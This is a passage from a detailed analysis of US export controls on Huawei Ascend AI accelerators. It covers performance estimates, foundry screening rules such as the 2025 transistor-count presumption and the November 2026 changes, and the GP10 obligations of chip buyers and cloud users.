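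The 24 cores in the later documents may be the count for one die. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* and *AMLA* both give 24 matrix cores per die and two dies per package. CSET also found that the core count in the documents for the 910B1 fell from 25 to 24. If Huawei made the same cut to each die of the 910C, the package went from 50 cores to 48, and a later document with a per-die count would list 24.

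Programmers treat the dies as separate units. Liu and colleagues, for instance, ran their largest simulation on 4,096 dies in 2,048 packages, each die with its own 64 GB of memory. It would be natural to treat the dies separately in a technical document too.

None of these sources discusses the documents that CSET read, so the explanation remains an inference. Huawei could also have planned a 24-core 910C and then abandoned it. Either way, the evidence that the chip customers received has two dies is now very strong, because it includes both teardowns and accounts from people who program the chip.

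The classification is the same under every figure in the table. Even if the whole package had only 24 active cores, its TPP would be 6,016, and at 1.8 GHz Huawei would have to switch off five more cores to bring it below 4,800. A classifier can put the chip under .a without resolving the dispute.

The same disagreement would matter a great deal under a rule that adds up TPP across chips. Morrison Foerster gives the data-centre threshold in the November 2026 rule as a total of 12 million TPP, which is about 960 chips at 12,500 TPP each, or about 2,000 at 6,016.

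Sources that agree on speed may still disagree about the hardware. For one die of the 910C, CSET's formula gives 376 TFLOPS, assuming 24 cores at 1.8 GHz and counting both matrix and vector units. Xue and colleagues list 378.9 TFLOPS, which corresponds to 25 cores at 1.85 GHz and the matrix units alone. If 25 cores at 1.85 GHz is right and the vector units count as well, the two-die package reaches 805 TFLOPS and a TPP of about 12,900.

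### A test on the original 910

The first-generation 910 poses the opposite problem, because its area is better documented than its speed. CSET lists five models with 30 to 32 active cores but found no speed figures from Huawei for two of them, the 910 A Pro and the 910 A Premium. Published FP16 speeds for the other three, and for cards containing them, range from 256 to 320 TFLOPS, or 4,096 to 5,120 TPP. The family therefore falls on both sides of the 4,800 limit.

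Working backwards from the area avoids the missing speeds. The compute die and Nimbus together come to about 624 square millimetres:

5.92 × 624 = 3,694

Any model with a TPP of about 3,700 or more, equivalent to 231 TFLOPS in FP16, falls under .a. The slowest published speed is 256 TFLOPS, so every model with a known speed falls under .a. A 30-core model would fall below 231 TFLOPS only if its clock were under 0.94 GHz, and the known speeds imply clocks between about 1.0 and 1.2 GHz. The two models without a listed speed are therefore almost certainly under .a too, especially since CSET treats the Premium as the fastest of the series.

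Leaving Nimbus out would have lowered the break-even TPP to about 2,700 and made the result look safer than it is. The omission would not have changed which control paragraph applies here, but the 910B4 shows that omitting a die of the same size could.

### When several sources are one source

The figure of 666 square millimetres for the area of the 910B die probably comes from a single measurement, which Tom's Hardware reported along with Kurnalsalts's photographs. A classifier who found the figure in four articles might count it as four measurements. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei's quad-chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs could use packaging tech*, says the die is "believed" to measure 665 square millimetres and multiplies that by four to estimate the size of a rumoured 910D. TrendForce then repeated the figure in a report that draws on Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's value of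 about 665 for each die of the 910C may come from the same photographs.

These values differ by less than one square millimetre, but the differences reflect only how people rounded the number. If the scale of the photographs was off by three per cent, every article's value is wrong by the same amount.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much repeated sources are worth. For n equally reliable sources whose errors have a correlation of r (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical):

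Effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Averaging four independent measurements would halve the expected error of a single one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the four are equivalent to only 1.08 independent sources, and averaging them reduces the error by about four per cent. Nobody can calculate this correlation for press reports, but someone classifying a chip can usually tell whether it is near 0 or near 1 by tracing each number to its origin.

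The estimate of the 910C's speed has a similar history. The figure of 800 TFLOPS circulated before the chip was on sale. In *Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's Best AI Chip*, Zuhair took it from a post by one analyst, who described the chip as essentially two 910Bs. Doubling the 910B's advertised 400 TFLOPS gives 800, and doubling its memory bandwidth gives the 3.2 terabytes per second in the same article. The estimate turned out to be close, but it was calculated from the older chip and could not have confirmed the new chip's speed.

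Correlation between the two inputs of a ratio causes larger errors. XPU.pub estimated the 910B's gain in performance by assuming that speed grows in proportion to silicon area. Dividing that speed by the area gives the older chip's performance density, whatever the new area is. If only the compute dies are counted, the fastest 910 has a density of 11.2, so the method would assign 11.2 to every 910B. The actual value is about 9.6 for the fastest 910B and 6.7 for the 910B4.

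CSET corrected the 910B3's clock speed to 1.8 GHz because that value makes the formula reproduce Huawei's claimed 313 TFLOPS. The match between the formula's result and Huawei's figure therefore does not confirm that figure.

The width of a range should therefore reflect the likely error of the original measurement. An independent measurement would improve the estimate more than any number of further articles citing the original. One already exists for the 910B's die, in an analysis that TechInsights completed in 2024, but the company releases such work mainly to subscribers.

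### One name, several chips

A classifier may not know which version of a chip a seller is offering. "Ascend 910B" covers at least four models with TPPs from 4,480 to 6,400, so the name has no single classification on speed alone. The plain name "Ascend 910" is more ambiguous. It covers the five models of 2019, but *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, *AMLA* and Liu and colleagues' simulation all use it for the two-die chip, so it can refer to chips with TPPs from about 4,100 to more than 12,000.

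The memory often identifies the chip when the name does not. These figures come from CSET, Liu and colleagues, and Xue and colleagues.

| Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Likely chip |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | 1.2 | First-generation 910 |
| 32 GB | 0.8 | 910B4 |
| 64 GB | 1.6 | 910B1, 910B2 or 910B3, or one die of a 910C |
| 128 GB | 3.2 | 910C, complete package |

If the chip's name could refer to several models and nothing shows which one it is, the classifier has to test the version most likely to disprove the conclusion. To show that every 910B falls under .a, the classifier would test the 910B4, which is the slowest version and appears to use the same die as the others. Showing that a whole family is outside the entry requires testing the fastest version or the one with the smallest die.

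Such an answer applies only to the listed versions. Huawei has already changed the 910B1's core count without changing its name, and it could sell dies with fewer working cores under an existing name. A 910B with 17 active cores at 1.8 GHz would have a TPP of about 4,260 and still fall under .a because of its density. With 15 cores, it would have a TPP of 3,760 and a density of 5.65, and would fall under .b.

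## How a chip manufacturer judges a customer's design

Before shipping wafers, a foundry has to decide whether export controls apply to the chip, often when no one has yet run the finished product. It knows its process, the die area and the order size. But the designer chooses the clock speed, the active cores and the number of dies in the package, so the foundry mostly has to rely on what the customer says about the chip's performance.

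The foundry also holds the design file (usually in a format called GDS), which describes the shapes to print on each layer of the wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in January 2025 that some contracts forbid foundries from analysing this file, and that performance is hard to judge from it. Like a die photograph, the file shows the cores but not the clock speed, and it covers one die, not the finished package.

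### Biren's changed specification

Biren, a designer in Shanghai, announced its BR100 accelerator in August 2022, with TSMC as the manufacturer. The advertised speed of 1,024 TFLOPS in a 16-bit format gives a TPP of 16,384. Biren's website listed the speed of its links to other chips as 640 gigabytes per second. Both figures exceeded the limits in the first US rule, issued two months later, which set the limit for links at 600 gigabytes per second.

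That October, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren, although TSMC had not yet concluded whether the chips exceeded the limits. In November, the Financial Times reported that Biren's website had cut the listed link speed by ten per cent to 576 gigabytes per second, just below the limit for links.

A designer can slow a chip's links through its settings, and may be able to speed them up again later. TSMC could therefore have made identical wafers for both versions of the specification, and it could not tell from the new figure whether the hardware had changed.

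Under the 2023 rule, the link speed no longer mattered because the BR100's TPP was more than three times the limit. BIS also put Biren on the Entity List.

### Designs cut down for TSMC

Reuters reported in June 2024 that two other Chinese designers, MetaX and Enflame of Shanghai, had submitted less powerful designs to TSMC in late 2023 so that it could keep making their chips. MetaX's was the C280, a slower version of its C500.

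A designer can legally reduce a chip's performance to get below the export-control limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. It is hard for the foundry to tell whether the chip is actually slower or its datasheet understates its performance. The foundry can see from the layout if the designer has removed cores, but if the designer leaves them in and promises to switch them off, the foundry has to rely on that promise, especially when another company does the packaging and testing.

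### The Sophgo orders

Huawei obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. In October 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's 910B, Reuters reported that TSMC had halted shipments to Sophgo because the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

Epoch AI's figure of roughly $500 million for the wafers is compatible with SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than 2.9 million dies. That sum buys 50,000 wafers at about $10,000 each, a commonly quoted price for TSMC's 7 nm process. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size, so 50,000 wafers would hold about 4 million dies, of which about 2.9 million would work at a yield of 72 per cent. The two estimates may share an origin, so their agreement does not confirm either. A letter published by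 the Senate Banking Committee in 2026 says only that Huawei ordered "potentially millions" of chips.

TSMC knew how much Sophgo was buying, whatever the exact quantity. Sophgo was a fairly small designer ordering tens of thousands of wafers of a very large die, which was reason to ask who would use the chips, even if the datasheet was in order.

The US government responded within weeks. According to Reuters, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows a civil penalty of twice the value of the transactions, which is $1 billion for transactions worth $500 million.

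In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable". The wording implies that the department had already acted against the company, but no fine or settlement appears to be public.

### The warning sign at 50 billion transistors

In October 2023, before Sophgo placed most of these orders, BIS added a "red flag" to its guidance for any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A foundry that saw this combination had to investigate, whatever the customer claimed about performance. If it still had doubts, it had to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

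The 910B's die could well have passed this test. Huawei has not published its transistor count, but we can estimate it roughly from two other accelerators made on TSMC's 7 nm process. Nvidia's A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, and the BR100 has 77 billion on 1,074, or about 66 and 72 million per square millimetre. At those densities, the 910B's die of 666 square millimetres would have between 44 and 48 billion transistors. A bare die also has no HBM, which is added during packaging. So the foundry might have seen neither part of the warning sign, although every known version of the 910B probably falls under 3A090.a.

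In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security likewise found that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still reach the 3A090 limits, and that the red flag did not help foundries check customers' claims about such chips. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company combine it with others into a controlled product.

### The presumption of January 2025

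BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. No one else who handles the chip has to presume this. The presumption also helps bring the chip under US law, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing depends on a 3A090 classification.

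The January 2025 rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished product has a low transistor count.
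- A packaging company on an approved list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. Authorised designer is a temporary status for companies headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly US allies or members of export-control regimes. Their ultimate parent company cannot be in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and they must give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes to BIS every quarter.

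The first route still relies on the designer's own performance figures. BIS reasoned that a company with a record of compliance, or one in a country that shares US aims, is less likely to lie. The other two routes depend on facts that the manufacturers can check. The foundry knows which process it used, and whoever packages the chip knows how many dies went into it.

### Counting the transistors

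The legal measure is the "aggregated approximated transistor count". BIS defines the count for each die as:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, whether or not the design uses them all. The aggregated count adds up the transistor counts of all logic dies in the final package that are made on a 16 or 14 nm process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. It excludes memory dies.

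TSMC's 7 nm process can fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to outside estimates. For a 300-square-millimetre die:

91 million × 300 = 27.3 billion

A package with one such die is below the basic limit of 30 billion transistors, but a package with two has 54.6 billion. The 910B's die comes to about 60.6 billion on its own, so the 2025 rule would have stopped the Sophgo orders unless TSMC had obtained a licence, whatever Sophgo said about the chip's speed.

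| TSMC process | Estimated density (million per mm²) | Die area that reaches 30 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | About 1,030, more than one die can have |
| 7 nm | 91 | About 330 |
| 5 nm | 138 | About 220 |
| 3 nm | 215 | About 140 |

The calculation deliberately overestimates the number of transistors, because real designs leave gaps and include structures that take up more room. For the BR100 it gives 97.7 billion, 27 per cent more than Biren's figure. A manufacturer can therefore be confident about a chip that passes by this method. If a chip is borderline, BIS lets the manufacturer estimate the number from the GDS file with standard design software. For example, the first method gives 36.4 billion transistors for a 7 nm die of 400 square millimetres, but the die would have only about 28.7 billion if it were as dense as the BR100.

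The second method depends on what counts as a transistor. Designers add dummy transistors, which do no work, to keep the surface of a wafer even during manufacturing. In *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025), the US industry's trade body asked BIS to exclude them from the count. In its note, BIS tells manufacturers to count "both active and passive" transistors, which seems to include the dummies.

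The limit stays at 30 billion transistors for a package with HBM. Without HBM it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation. The text has no separate limit for 2028. Another paragraph reverses the test, so that foundries must presume chips *below* the limits are controlled, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes clear in its explanation of the rule that it meant chips above them. BIS reissued the entry in February 2025 to correct a different mistake but left both passages unchanged.

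A low transistor count doesn't prove that a chip is outside 3A090.a. If the 300-square-millimetre die above had the performance density of the fastest original Ascend 910, about 8.2, its TPP would be 2,460 and 3A090.a would cover it. An approved packager could still truthfully attest that it has 27.3 billion transistors. BIS considered it very unlikely that a chip under the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is reasonable for the large chips companies use to train models, but less so for smaller accelerators.

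SIA wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which would be safer than the 30 billion limit. A chip with 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 920 at the A100's ratio of performance to transistors, well below the 1,600 at which controls begin. At the H100's ratio, it would have a TPP of nearly 2,000. The exemption would therefore let through few chips that should be controlled if they were made on a 7 nm process, but could let through some made on newer processes.

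SIA also objected that a foundry relying on a packager's attestation had to get it before shipping the wafer, when the packager had not yet seen the product and could describe only the planned package. It asked BIS to exempt wafers that carry prototypes for several customers, with a few hundred dies of each design, and suggested a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer if BIS wanted one. That many chips would be of little use for training a large model, but they would help a designer debug an accelerator before having it made in volume elsewhere.

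### Doubts about whether the rule still applied

A foundry could use the presumption to classify a chip, but it also needed to know where it could send the chip without a licence. In January 2025 it needed a licence to send a 3A090.a chip almost anywhere, because another new regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, had introduced a worldwide licence requirement for these chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, which left it unclear whether a foundry in Taiwan still needed a licence to send a presumed 3A090.a chip to a packager in Singapore, for example.

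Members of Congress from both parties pressed BIS to close the gap. Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim warned in June 2026 that subsidiaries of Chinese firms could order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC, according to the Miami Herald. The Senate Banking Committee letter cites a Politico report from the same month that the Commerce Department had dropped plans for tighter guidance.

In August, Alper reported for Reuters that Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, had also called on BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. He was concerned that the May 2025 announcement had left it unclear whether foundries could export unpackaged advanced dies to companies without approval.

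### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule and makes two changes for foundries and packagers. The National Law Review (2026) explains these changes most clearly.

The first change removes both transistor-count routes for designers that are in a listed country or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one. The list covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and three existing US country groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5), which include China and Russia. For these designers, only approved or authorised status can overcome the presumption.

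Under the second change, foundries and packagers now need a licence to ship an advanced-node 3A090.a chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. This requirement replaces the earlier worldwide one, which had been in doubt since May 2025.

| Designer | What can overcome the presumption |
|---|---|
| Approved | The designer's own datasheet or statement |
| Authorised | The same, with quarterly reports from the foundry to BIS |
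| Neither, with no tie to a listed country | A low transistor count, attested by a foundry that packages the chip itself or by an approved packager |
| Neither, and tied to a listed country | Nothing, so the foundry or packager must follow the licence rules for 3A090.a |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the change gives the government oversight of companies from certain countries when they use advanced factories in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists foreign manufacturing as one of three ways Chinese companies could obtain advanced computing power. The rule also restricts the other two, renting chips in foreign data centres and diverting chips through third countries. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

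*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, describes the scheme that BIS wanted to stop. A Chinese company sets up a front company in Southeast Asia, which divides a design into dies below the transistor limit and orders them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The attestation would be true for each package, but the buyer could still accumulate a lot of computing power.

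### Who bears the cost

The presumption makes the foundry's task much easier for a chip like the 910B. The foundry can tell that the order needs attention from the process name and die area alone, and it can check both without opening the customer's design file. The same calculation would have flagged the BR100, regardless of the link speed listed on Biren's website.

The drawback is that the presumption covers many chips that have little to do with AI training. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3 nm process, has 19 billion transistors on about 109 square millimetres. The legal calculation puts the count at about 23 billion, so until November 2026 a low-count attestation could have overcome the presumption. Xiaomi can have neither approved nor authorised status because its headquarters are in China. TSMC must therefore presume that this phone chip is a data-centre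 accelerator, and apply for a licence whenever the rules for 3A090.a require one.

The 2026 change gives up some accuracy to make evasion harder. A Chinese designer with an ordinary chip could previously rely on a physical measurement, but now the designer's nationality determines whether that measurement counts. The change closes the loophole for small accelerators, but a licence officer now has to separate them from phone and car chips, which the transistor count had done automatically, though imperfectly.

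Holland & Knight points out that Israel is outside the groups of countries whose companies can be authorised, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. The new licence requirement applies to their 3A090.a chips even when the customer is in a friendly country.

The treatment of smaller Israeli chips is less certain. Israel is in group D:4, so on a literal reading its designers also lose the transistor-count routes. But earlier AI chip controls exempted D:4 countries that were also in group A:6, as Israel is, and BIS described the change as applying to designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. A public clarification from BIS would help, because the literal reading would affect every Israeli company that uses a modern process and lacks approved status.

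According to 이, small designers elsewhere also relied on the routes that BIS has narrowed, because many of them lacked approved status. Packagers could lose business too. Six of the 24 companies on the approved packaging list are South Korean, including Samsung, and their attestations no longer count for designers tied to the listed countries.

Approval is the obvious remedy, but it takes time. Authorised designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for it. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give the agency longer to process applications. After that date, only designers that have applied count as authorised, and only for 180 days. The original text counts the 180 days from the application, so a company that applied in March 2026 and is still waiting could lose its status as soon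 as the deadline passes. The summary of the extension can also be read to mean that the 180 days start at the deadline.

The foundry now has to judge the company behind the design more than the design, and ownership can be as hard to verify as a chip's clock speed. A front company in Taiwan or Germany that concealed its Chinese parent could claim authorised status and sign a false datasheet. Government vetting should make this harder once the temporary category ends. For now the foundry has to find the hidden owner itself, using a BIS questionnaire that covers, among other things, whether anyone in the transaction seems to be overpaying.

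## What buyers and users can decide from an estimate

A foundry can turn down a design before making the chip. But by the time a company considers buying finished Chinese chips, any violation of US export rules has usually already happened, either when the designer sent its files to the foundry or when the foundry sent back the chips. The buyer can still break the law by using the chips. A performance estimate helps the buyer judge whether those earlier shipments needed a licence, but it can't show whether anyone got one.

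The same problem now arises for companies that import no hardware. According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), Huawei opened the service to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, two months after launching it at home. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes.

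### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies everywhere about General Prohibition 10 (GP10). This rule forbids, among other things, buying, using, storing, financing, transporting or servicing an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) while knowing that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it.

BIS presumes that GP10 applies to any chip that meets the 3A090 parameters if a company based in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, developed or produced it. (The same goes for Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.) Because production alone is enough, the presumption would also cover a chip designed outside China if a Chinese foundry made it.

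BIS names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples and says the list is not exhaustive. Someone offered one of these chips doesn't need an estimate. BIS doesn't distinguish between versions of the 910B, so the doubts about the 910B4's silicon area don't matter to a buyer. BIS gives no performance figures for the named chips, so a buyer can't use the list to check an estimate of another chip.

Companies used to encounter GP10 mainly after they had exported something illegally themselves. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that they then had to leave the item alone until BIS granted a waiver. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, traces the newer approach to 2022, when BIS began listing aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in violation of the rules. After that, anyone who serviced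 a listed aircraft could hardly claim not to know about the apparent violation.

The evidence behind the chip list is less direct than the evidence behind the aircraft list. BIS lists particular aircraft that made particular flights, but it lists whole models of chips and infers the violation from how companies generally design and make them. This inference is strong for the 910B and 910C, because teardowns found TSMC dies in them and Huawei had obtained such dies through Sophgo. It is weaker for a small designer whose supply chain nobody has traced.

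### Whether the list now includes the 950

BIS promised to update the list as needed, but there is no sign that it has added the Ascend 950 series. None of the announcements in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) from late July 2025 to mid-November 2026 mentions a new chip. BIS announced there in September 2025 that it had removed eight Belarusian aircraft from its other GP10 list, so one might expect it to announce the addition of a chip too.

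This evidence is only suggestive, because BIS doesn't announce everything on that page. For example, the page has no entry for the 31 May 2026 guidance on exports to Chinese companies' offices abroad, which National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes. A buyer should check the current guidance itself.

A buyer of the 950 only needs to know whether the chip falls under 3A090, because the presumption covers both of the entry's paragraphs that apply to processors. The 950PR in Huawei's Atlas 350 card has a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,240. If the chip has about 800 square millimetres of logic, as Epoch AI estimates, it would be outside the entry only if its TPP were below 2,400, which is less than 40 per cent of the 6,240 figure.

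### Steps for a buyer

1. Find out exactly which chip is on offer. If it is a 910B, 910C or 910D, go to step 4.
2. Find out who designed and made it. If no company from China or another country covered by the guidance did either, the presumption does not apply.
3. Work out the range of TPP and, where necessary, performance density. If the whole range is inside 3A090, go to step 4. If the range is only partly inside, look for better figures. If it is wholly outside, check whether Huawei or another company with a footnote 1 or 4 on the Entity List was involved.
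4. Ask the supplier to show that BIS authorised two transfers: the production technology from the designer to the foundry, and the chip from the foundry to the designer or seller.
5. Without proof of both, do not buy, rent, finance or use the chip unless BIS authorises it.

Step 3 includes the Entity List check because GP10 can still apply to a Huawei chip that is too slow to be covered by the presumption about 3A090 chips. This can happen if the foundry made the chip without a required licence.

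Step 4 will often fail. A reseller may not know which foundry made the dies, and different samples of the 910C may contain dies from different foundries. Even a genuine licence is not enough if it covered other parties or has expired. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* advises buyers to confirm that the authorisations "were, and remain, in effect".

A buyer should also ask about authorisation before discussing price or delivery. Lichtenbaum notes that the EAR separately prohibits negotiations to facilitate activities that GP10 forbids.

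The presumption is probably easiest to rebut for the original Ascend 910. Every version with a known speed meets the 3A090 parameters, but TSMC stopped making the chip when the Huawei rule took effect in September 2020, before the 2022 controls existed. The two authorisations may therefore never have been necessary for those chips. A buyer would need evidence of when the particular chip was made and shipped, and reselling it today could still require a separate licence.

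### What "high probability" asks of someone with press figures

The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability but doesn't specify a percentage. The authorities can infer awareness when someone consciously disregards facts they know or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

For a chip that BIS has not named, the buyer has two things to consider:

Probability of a violation = probability that the chip meets 3A090 × probability of a violation if it does

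BIS says that the second probability is high. The estimate mainly affects the first, the probability that a chip meets 3A090. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer puts the second at 90 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 90 per cent for the 950, which almost certainly meets 3A090. For a chip with an even chance of meeting it, the result is 45 per cent, which is hard to call high.

A Chinese designer without an Entity List footnote might offer a data-centre chip whose peak speed the press gives as 280 TOPS, without saying in which number format. The buyer can't keep the result at 45 per cent by refusing to look further.

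| Format of the 280 TOPS | TPP | When the chip is outside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1,120 | At any size |
| 8-bit | 2,240 | If its logic covers more than 700 mm² |
| 16-bit | 4,480 | If its logic covers more than 2,800 mm² |

The buyer could settle the format with one question to the supplier. If the supplier refuses to answer, going ahead becomes harder to defend. If the answer is 8 bits, the buyer would still need the die area. The definition of knowledge doesn't seem to require a small company to commission a teardown, but the company does have to follow up on the facts it already has.

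One credible figure above the limits can be enough to make a buyer aware of the risk, but to clear a chip, the buyer must rule out every way it could exceed them. For example, the press may have reported the chip's speed in the slower number format, or the speed of only one of the two dies in a package. A published figure can clear a chip if it is far enough below the limits to allow for such errors. A chip with a complete datasheet and a TPP of 500 would remain below 1,600 even if its true TPP were three times as high.

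Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) call decisions about how much checking is enough "inherently subjective". That seems right for a chip near a limit, but there is much less room for judgement with the named Ascend models and the 950.

### Renting time on a chip

The guidance does not specifically discuss cloud customers, but GP10 covers "use", and a company that trains a model on rented Ascend chips is using them in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone who only sends questions to a chatbot that runs on them is much further removed from using the chips. BIS has apparently not distinguished between the two cases.

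Older BIS advice is a weak defence for a cloud company that offers an Ascend service. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. That advice was about whether the service counts as an export, whereas GP10 applies to anyone who uses the chip with knowledge of a violation.

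Customers who don't know which chip a service uses are in a better position, at least until they have reason to ask. Huawei sells the new service under the Ascend 950 name, so its customers can't easily claim they don't know which chip it uses.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed conclude that data-centre companies that want to comply with US rules would have to stop using such chips until the supplier confirms the authorisations or BIS grants one. Buying the chips before May 2025 would not exempt a company, because GP10 covers each further use.

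### Four possible responses

| Response | What it requires | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the offer | A model name or a rough estimate | Avoids the GP10 risk | May cause legal trouble in China |
| Treat the chip as controlled and wait | Proof from the supplier, or authorisation from BIS | Leaves the purchase possible | The proof may never arrive |
| Ask BIS | Technical data or a full account of the plan | An official answer | Takes time, and the buyer may lack the data |
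| Test a sample | A chip and the means to examine it | Better performance figures | Does not show whether anyone had a licence |

Declining makes most sense for a company that has other chips to choose from. Treating the chip as controlled is more useful when the company might get a waiver. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) points out that the licence exceptions for advanced chips don't help here, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

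BIS can classify an item, which tells the applicant which entry on the control list covers it, or issue an advisory opinion, which explains how the rules apply to a planned activity. Under the EAR, BIS should answer classification requests within 14 days and requests for advisory opinions within 30, though a difficult case could take longer.

To request a classification from BIS, a buyer needs specifications that Chinese designers tend to withhold. BIS does not treat a classification as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR, and a classification would not show whether an earlier shipment had a licence. An advisory opinion on the actual purchase would usually be more useful to a buyer. Requesting a classification for a 910B has little point, because BIS has already described it as a 3A090 chip.

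BIS says it will not pursue anyone who obtains such a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, such as destructive testing, to determine "the technical capabilities of an ..." (integrated circuit). A speed test on one sample should also qualify. A pilot project that runs customers' work on a rack of servers probably would not, even if the company calls it an evaluation.

The allowance is a promise by BIS about its enforcement. It doesn't make the chip lawful, and it doesn't mention the company that sells the sample. A tester who later used the chip for work other than testing would lose the allowance's protection.

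Testing is also a poor way to clear a purchase, because a slow result doesn't prove that the chip is slow. Opening the package could make the buyer's position worse, because if a lab found a TSMC die in a recent Huawei chip, the buyer would have physical evidence that someone had evaded the controls. The allowance is most useful to chip analysts, competitors and governments.

### How far the guidance reaches

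Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on both Americans and foreigners. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) compares it to an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence, but addressed to a whole industry. Mondaq describes it more mildly, as "interpretive guidance" that using the chips "risks violating" the EAR.

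BIS's first press release in May 2025 said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced that wording with a warning about the risks of using the chips.

The milder reading fits the final text better. The guidance gives notice of an existing rule, and BIS would presumably still have to establish that a particular chip was subject to the EAR and that someone had violated the rules. Lichtenbaum takes the stricter view that a company may be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorised the chip's production. The difference matters little to someone deciding whether to buy a 910C, because on either reading the buyer would be going ahead despite a written warning from BIS, usually without evidence to rebut it.

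Companies that never handle a Chinese chip have more reason to care about the disagreement. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that GP10 applies to most activities connected with these chips, including supplying a part that someone else will build into a server with such a chip and updating software that supports the chip's use.

Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this unclear, because the supplier is not obviously using or servicing the chip. The case for covering software is stronger than for parts, because an update that keeps an accelerator working is at least close to servicing it, while someone who supplies a cooling fan does nothing to the chip itself. BIS could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its interpretation, as Lichtenbaum suggests.

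Even an uncertain threat can affect an Ascend buyer, because American suppliers may choose to avoid the risk. Lichtenbaum advises them to find out whether their customers have these chips and to get confirmation that those customers are complying with the EAR. A data centre that installs Ascend servers could therefore find it harder to get parts and software for its other machines. Banks have a similar concern, since GP10 also covers financing.

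A foreign user's only connection with the United States may be the American technology that BIS says went into making the chip. BIS has penalised foreign companies over that kind of connection. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for selling Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software without a licence, according to BIS. But Bosch was supplying Huawei, and none of the penalties that BIS has announced on the same page since July 2025 was for using an Ascend chip.

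As well as a fine, a foreign company risks being put on the Entity List. Crowell & Moring note that BIS can list a company for acting against US interests even if it has broken no US law. A listing could do more damage than a fine to a company that depends on American equipment.

### China's response

China denounced the guidance and invoked its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. According to Freshfields, China warned that anyone who carries out or helps carry out the "discriminatory restrictive measures" could face legal and administrative consequences there. The 2021 law also lets Chinese companies sue for damages in Chinese courts.

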